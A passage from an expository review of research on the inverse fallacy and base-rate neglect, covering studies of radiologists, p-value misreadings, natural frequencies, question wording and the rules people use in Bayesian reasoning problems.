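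This makes it hard to blame inversion entirely on misleading word problems. But Dawes and colleagues described their result as neglect of base rates, and their method can't show which of the two probabilities people had in mind. Someone may sense that talkativeness and friendliness go together and use that impression to answer both questions.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* again supplied the numbers, but tested people whose work involves such judgments. The researchers recruited 28 radiologists, including three mammography specialists, at conferences in Chicago. They told the radiologists how common breast cancer was in a group of patients, how accurate a computer-aided detection system was, and whether the system had classified a mammogram as positive or negative, but did not show them the mammogram. On average, the radiologists overestimated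 the probability of cancer by 30 percentage points.

The numbers varied enough to distinguish base-rate neglect from the inverse fallacy. For instance, with a base rate of 5%, a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 50%, a positive result means a 9% chance of cancer. Someone who neglected the base rate would say 66%, and someone who confused the two conditional probabilities would say 95%.

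The researchers concluded that neither error fully explained the radiologists' estimates, but the statistical test behind this conclusion is less persuasive than it sounds. As they describe it, they compared the inverse fallacy's predictions with those of a model that used all the information, and found a significant difference. That difference doesn't show which predictions were closer to the radiologists' estimates. Their test of base-rate neglect was similar, and a separate analysis found that the base rate had no significant influence on the radiologists' estimates. It did influence the estimates of 25 people without medical training, whose answers were even further from the correct ones.

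Two other results are more convincing. When the system reported cancer, the radiologists took into account its false-positive rate, which they would have ignored if they were simply giving the hit rate. In some problems, the system never missed a cancer, so the probability of a negative result given cancer was zero, and so was the probability of cancer given a negative result. Inversion and base-rate neglect both lead to the correct answer of zero, but the radiologists' estimates were still too high.

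### Researchers and p-values

The "Fisherian algorithm" is named after a misreading of significance tests that also affects p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (usually that a treatment has no effect) is true, but people mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

This mistake can be serious. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work. They get a significant result for 80% of the treatments that work and 5% of the ones that don't. That gives them 80 significant results for treatments that work and 45 for treatments that don't, so 36% of their significant results are false alarms, not 5%.

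Base-rate neglect alone doesn't easily explain the mistake either. Someone who treated "effect" and "no effect" as equally common would still need to know how probable the data are if the treatment works, and a p-value doesn't provide that.

Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022), in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, surveyed 75 doctoral students and 64 statisticians and epidemiologists in Sweden. They described a significant result with a p-value of 0.024 and asked what respondents could conclude about the null hypothesis. Sixty-three percent concluded that the null hypothesis was improbable, and another 17% that the result proved it untrue. The statisticians and epidemiologists were less likely than the students to see the result as proof (9% against 24%), but more likely to choose "improbable" (73% against 53%).

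These figures probably overstate how many people commit the inverse fallacy. "Improbable" is a vague word, and a respondent could have meant only that the result counted against the null hypothesis. The researchers recognized that their informal wording might have affected how people understood the question, but they considered the answer wrong on any reading. A clearer test would have been to ask for the probability of the null hypothesis and count how many people answered 2.4%.

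Earlier in the survey, respondents had read about a trial of a new treatment, which was homeopathic for half of them. In that half, 17% answered correctly about both the null hypothesis and the researcher's own hypothesis, compared with 6% of the rest. Perhaps an implausible treatment reminded them that a significant result isn't the only thing that matters. The researchers had not set out to test this and called the finding tentative.

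People outside Sweden also make this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that treating a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis was one of the most common errors. Two of the reviewers had also conducted the Swedish survey, which is one of the 55 studies. The reviewers did not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies asked different people different questions.

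Some of those questions were also faulty. In one study, all three answers offered for the meaning of a p-value were wrong. Another counted respondents as correct if they concluded from a small p-value that a difference was not due to chance. The best evidence of inversion comes from a study of 247 Australian general practitioners, who had to explain their answers in their own words. Only 29% interpreted the p-value correctly, and the explanations most often described it as either the probability that a hypothesis was true or a simple threshold for declaring one treatment better than another.

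## Do people substitute an easier question, or does the task mislead them?

Someone who answers 80% to the mammography problem has given the probability of a positive test if a woman has cancer, when the question asked for the probability of cancer if she tests positive. Psychologists explain this mistake in two main ways. The person may find the question too hard and unknowingly answer an easier one. Or they may be capable of answering it, but the wording of the problem or the form of its numbers misleads them.

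If people substitute an easier question, they should make the error less often when they think harder, but they should keep making it after a researcher rewords the problem if an easy answer is still available. If the task misleads them, a clearer version should reduce the error even when people think no harder. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Which easier question?

Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out the idea of attribute substitution in 2002. When people have to make a difficult judgment, they often report a related one that comes to mind more readily, without noticing the switch. For example, when asked how likely a shy, tidy man is to be a librarian, they judge how much he resembles a librarian. They reach this answer through quick, intuitive thinking and fail to reject it through slower, deliberate thinking.

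In the mammography problem, the easier question could be about similarity, the strength of the evidence, or the hit rate itself.

Kahneman and Tversky offered similarity as the explanation in the 1970s. A positive mammogram is typical of cancer, so cancer seems likely, however rare it is. But a sense of similarity doesn't specify a number, so it can't explain why people say 80% in particular, unless they look for a figure to express their impression and settle on the hit rate.

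Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play*, argue that people answer a question about evidence when they were asked about belief. They measure evidence by how many times more probable a result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the mammogram, this ratio is 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.3, and statisticians often call a ratio of 8 or more strong evidence. Belief concerns how probable the hypothesis is given the result, and a woman with a positive mammogram still has only an 8% chance of cancer. On this view, people who give a high answer correctly see that the result is strong evidence but have misunderstood the question.

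The argument is appealing because it makes the error look sensible, but Shetty and colleagues report no experiment. It also fits base-rate neglect better than the inverse fallacy. The strength of the evidence depends on the false-positive rate, but people who commit the inverse fallacy ignore that rate and simply give the hit rate. The obvious way to convert odds of 8.3 to 1 into a probability, dividing 8.3 by 9.3, gives 89%, which is the answer of someone who neglects the base rate.

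Only the hit rate itself leads directly to 80%. Gugga and Corter (2014) point out in *Effects of Temporal and Causal Schemas on Probability Problem Solving* that Villejoubert and Mandel's explanation was simply that the two conditional probabilities sound alike. This differs slightly from Kahneman and Frederick's idea that people substitute an easier question, because someone who mishears a question is still answering what they think they were asked. People would say 80% in either case, so the answer alone can't tell us which explanation is right.

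### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage blamed the way the numbers are presented. They rewrote the mammography problem in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single sample, such as 8 out of 10 women with cancer testing positive. People then don't need to multiply by the base rate, because the counts of true and false positives (8 and 95) already reflect it.

Barbey and Sloman (2007) report in *Base-rate respect* that 16% of answers were correct with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. They also describe Gigerenzer's study of 48 doctors, in which the same change raised the success rate from 10% to 46%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby got a bigger improvement with another medical problem, from 12% to 72%.

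Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation for why people reason well with counts and badly with percentages. For most of human history, they argued, people learned how common things were by encountering them one at a time, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that the mind has a specialized mechanism for frequencies.

Natural frequencies usually help less than these early results suggest. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, the average success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) investigated why the other three quarters still failed in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. They found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and so faced the harder calculation again.

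These people replaced an easy calculation with a hard one, so the idea that people substitute an easier question doesn't explain their behavior well. The researchers compare it to a classic experiment on water jars, in which people who had learned a complicated way of measuring out water kept using it when a simple one would do. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and fractions, and students may feel that counts aren't proper mathematics.

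People can also commit the inverse fallacy with natural frequencies, since they can copy "8 out of 10" as easily as "80%". One would therefore expect frequencies to reduce base-rate neglect more than inversion. But Gugga and Corter report that Villejoubert and Mandel found fewer inversions with frequencies, possibly because the wording of the question changes too. The phrase "how many of the women with a positive mammogram" makes it clear which group to count.

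### Clearer sets and causal stories

Laura Macchi argued in 2000 that partitive wording, which presents each number as a share of a clearly defined group, matters more than the use of counts. "80% of the women who have cancer test positive" is partitive even though it uses a percentage. "If a woman has cancer, the probability is 80% that she will test positive" makes it less clear which group the 80% refers to.

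Later work supports the idea that people can manage percentages. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several such studies. Ottley and colleagues compared versions of one problem that differed only in their text, and success rates ranged from about 5% to over 40%. Girotto and Gonzalez improved performance without natural frequencies by asking separately for the two numbers that make up the answer, the size of the larger group and the size of the relevant part of it.

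Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students diagrams that already displayed all the relevant conditional probabilities, so the students only had to find the right one. With one type of diagram, they solved 73% of the problems stated in probabilities and 80% of those stated in natural frequencies. Most of these students could therefore tell P(H|D) from P(D|H) when the diagram showed both. The standard problem gives P(D|H) and asks people to work out P(H|D), which may be why so many answer with the number they were given. But advanced medical students have more practice with such questions than most people.

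Krynski and Tenenbaum thought people reason by building a causal picture of the situation, and the standard mammography problem doesn't explain why a woman without cancer would test positive. Their 2007 version kept the numbers but added a cause, a benign cyst that can also produce a positive mammogram. According to Fenwick and colleagues, this raised the success rate from 16% to 42%.

The cyst might reduce inversion in particular, because it makes people think about false positives. But the benefit isn't reliable. Hayes and colleagues found that causal information sometimes made people's errors smaller without leading them to the correct answer. They concluded that a causal story draws attention to particular numbers but doesn't ensure that people combine them properly.

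### Questions that run backwards

People find it easier to reason forward, from cause to effect, than backward, from effect to cause. Suppose you draw two marbles, without replacement, from an urn with two white and two black ones. If the first is white, the chance that the second is white is one third. If you know only that the second is white, the chance that the first was white is also one third. Ruma Falk found that most people could answer the forward question, but many thought the backward one was meaningless.

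A question about the probability of cancer after a positive test also goes from effect to cause, because the cancer came first and caused the result. Perhaps people reverse the question without noticing. Gugga and Corter tested this idea on 123 students taking an introductory statistics course at a graduate school of education. The students had just covered conditional probability and could use their notes and a calculator.

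One problem was about a friend traveling by bus. In the forward version, he has a 90% chance of being on time if he catches an express bus and a 65% chance if he catches a local one, and 60% of the buses are local. How likely is he to be on time? In the reversed version, he has caught an express on 90% of the days when he is on time and on 65% of the days when he is late, and he is late on 60% of days. How likely is he to catch an express? Both versions require the same arithmetic, and the answer to each is 75%.

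The other problem concerned students who may or may not study for an exam. The forward version called for the probability that a student who had studied would fail, and the reversed version called for the probability that a student who had passed had not studied.

Gugga and Corter looked at the students' written work to see whether they had set down the conditional probabilities correctly, and if not, whether they had transposed them:

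| Problem | Students | Wrote the conditional incorrectly | Transposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, forward | 55 | 14 | 0 |
| Bus, reversed | 68 | 29 | 15 |
| Exam, forward | 67 | 23 | 2 |
| Exam, reversed | 55 | 35 | 11 |

In the bus problem, 22% of the students who got the reversed version transposed the conditional, and nobody who got the forward version did. In the exam problem, transpositions also made up a larger share of the errors in the reversed version (11 of 35) than in the forward version (2 of 23), but the difference was only marginally significant. The reversed exam question also contained the words "did not", which may have made it harder for reasons unrelated to the reversal. The most common error in the forward exam problem, made by 14 students, was confusing the conditional probability with the probability that both events happen.

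This is some of the best evidence that people misread the conditional, because it includes their working as well as their answers. The bus problem shows this most clearly, since the students transposed a probability stated in the problem before they had any difficult question to avoid. The exam problem is closer to the inverse fallacy because the students had to find the conditional probability themselves.

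The order of events had little effect on whether students reached the correct answer. In the bus problem, 58% solved the forward version and 53% solved the reversed one. In the exam problem, the figures were 25% and 20%. Neither difference was significant, perhaps because students could make so many other mistakes.

Order can't account for every inversion either. Participants in the personality study by Dawes and colleagues equated the two conditional probabilities even though talkativeness doesn't come before friendliness.

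### One explanation or two?

Barbey and Sloman's explanation includes both substitution and the effects of the task. They argued that people reason with an associative system, which relies on similarity and memory, and a rule-based system, which takes more effort and can handle simple operations on sets. People fall back on association and neglect the base rate when it is unclear how the sets in a problem are related. They can apply a rule they already know if it is clear that the true positives are a subset of all positives.

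This explains why natural frequencies help without assuming that people have a special mechanism for counts. Barbey and Sloman compare it to long division, which works with Arabic numerals but not with Roman ones. The account also leads them to expect people to do better with more time, incentive or ability. Fenwick and colleagues cite evidence that ability helps even with natural frequencies, since people with better working memory and those more inclined to question their first intuition do better.

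In a commentary on the article, Mandel accepted that nested sets explain how people perform on these problems but thought the theory would be better without the two systems. If people succeed when they can see the sets and fail when they can't, that already explains their performance. Attributing the failures to an associative system is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Some errors do seem to take too much work to be associative. People who subtract the false-positive rate from the hit rate are following a rule, though a wrong one, and so are people who convert counts into percentages. People can also carefully count the wrong sets. In an experiment from Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count*, the experimenter dealt two of five cards to a participant, kept three, and then turned over two of his own that were not the ace. The chance that he held the ace was still three in five,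 because he could always find two such cards to turn over. Most people counted the three remaining face-down cards and said one in three. When he only pointed to the two cards instead of turning them over, correct answers rose from 8% to 26%.

Copying the hit rate takes no effort, so it is the error that best fits the associative system. But a person could also copy it after thinking hard and finding no better approach, so Mandel's objection seems right on the available evidence. The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest, since Mandel later noted that most researchers on both sides accept that natural frequencies help because they clarify the sets, match the data to the question and simplify the arithmetic.

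### Sorting people by the rule they use

An average success rate conceals how people got their answers. Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023), in *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, compared theories that assume everyone reasons in the same way with the idea that different people use different rules. They analyzed more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in probabilities and credited someone with a rule only if the answer matched it almost exactly. Six rules accounted for about 64% of the answers and fitted the data better than any single process did. In the mammography problem, these rules would give:

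| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hit rate only | 80% |
| 100% minus the false-positive rate | 90.4% |
| Hit rate minus false-positive rate | 70.4% |
| Base rate only | 1% |
| Base rate times hit rate | 0.8% |
| Bayes' theorem | 7.8% |

None of the rules gives 89%, so base-rate neglect in the strict sense doesn't appear here either. "100% minus the false-positive rate" is similar to the inverse fallacy, because it gives the probability that a healthy woman tests negative instead of the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

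In three further experiments, people whose answers matched Bayes' theorem took longer than the rest and usually said they had used all three numbers. Fenwick and colleagues object that a matching answer doesn't show how someone reached it, just as a child may get 15 by multiplying 3 by 5 or by adding three fives. The same problem applies to the 80% rule, which Woike and colleagues call "representativeness". The name suggests that people judged similarity, but someone who misread the question would be put in the same group.

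If people used the rule out of fixed habit, rewording a problem wouldn't affect whether they used it. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, put the same numbers into two stories. In one, a computer picks urn A 25% of the time and urn B 75% of the time, then draws a ball from the chosen urn. Urn A is 80% green and urn B is 20% green. If the ball is green, how likely is it to have come from urn A? The other story is a cab problem in which 25% of the cabs are Green and the witness is right 80% of the time. The correct answer to both is 57%.

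Few people answered anything close to 57% for either problem. With the urns, many answered 25%, 50% or 80%. With the cabs, far more people answered 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people solved both problems, much of the change came from those who gave the base rate for the urns and then the hit rate for the cabs. So the change in wording led some people to switch rules.

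Bordalo and colleagues think this happens because the wording changes which feature of the problem people notice, and they describe the result as a form of question substitution. They tested this by making small changes to the wording. When they named the urns after colors and said that a ball "matched" its urn 80% of the time, the ratio of people who gave the hit rate to people who gave the base rate rose from 0.8 to 2.2. When they called the witness "very unreliable" but kept the accuracy at 80%, more people gave the base rate. People's accounts of what they had considered changed in the same direction.

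Changing only the numbers can have this effect. In another pair of urn problems, the researchers raised the hit rate from 70% to 90% and kept the base rate at 15%. The share of people who answered with the hit rate rose from 16% to 23%, and the share who answered with the base rate fell from 33% to 23%. The more informative evidence should have led everyone to raise their estimates somewhat, but some people stopped using the base rate and others went on ignoring the evidence.

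We can't tell from these experiments which easier question people answered when they said 80%. As in Bar-Hillel's cab problem, inversion and base-rate neglect both lead to the same number. People could also have reached 80% by answering "How often does a ball match its urn?" Bordalo and colleagues note that researchers could detect people who think only about urn A by using urns that aren't mirror images.

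Changing the question produced a clearer case of substitution. When people were asked how likely it was that the ball came from A, without any mention of B, the share who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%. Twenty percent is the probability that the computer picks A *and* draws a green ball (0.25 × 0.80). It is lower than the base rate of 25%, even though a green ball is evidence for A.

Natural frequencies didn't prevent this error. When the problem used counts, many more people gave the correct answer if the question mentioned both urns, but the most common answer was 20% if it left out urn B.
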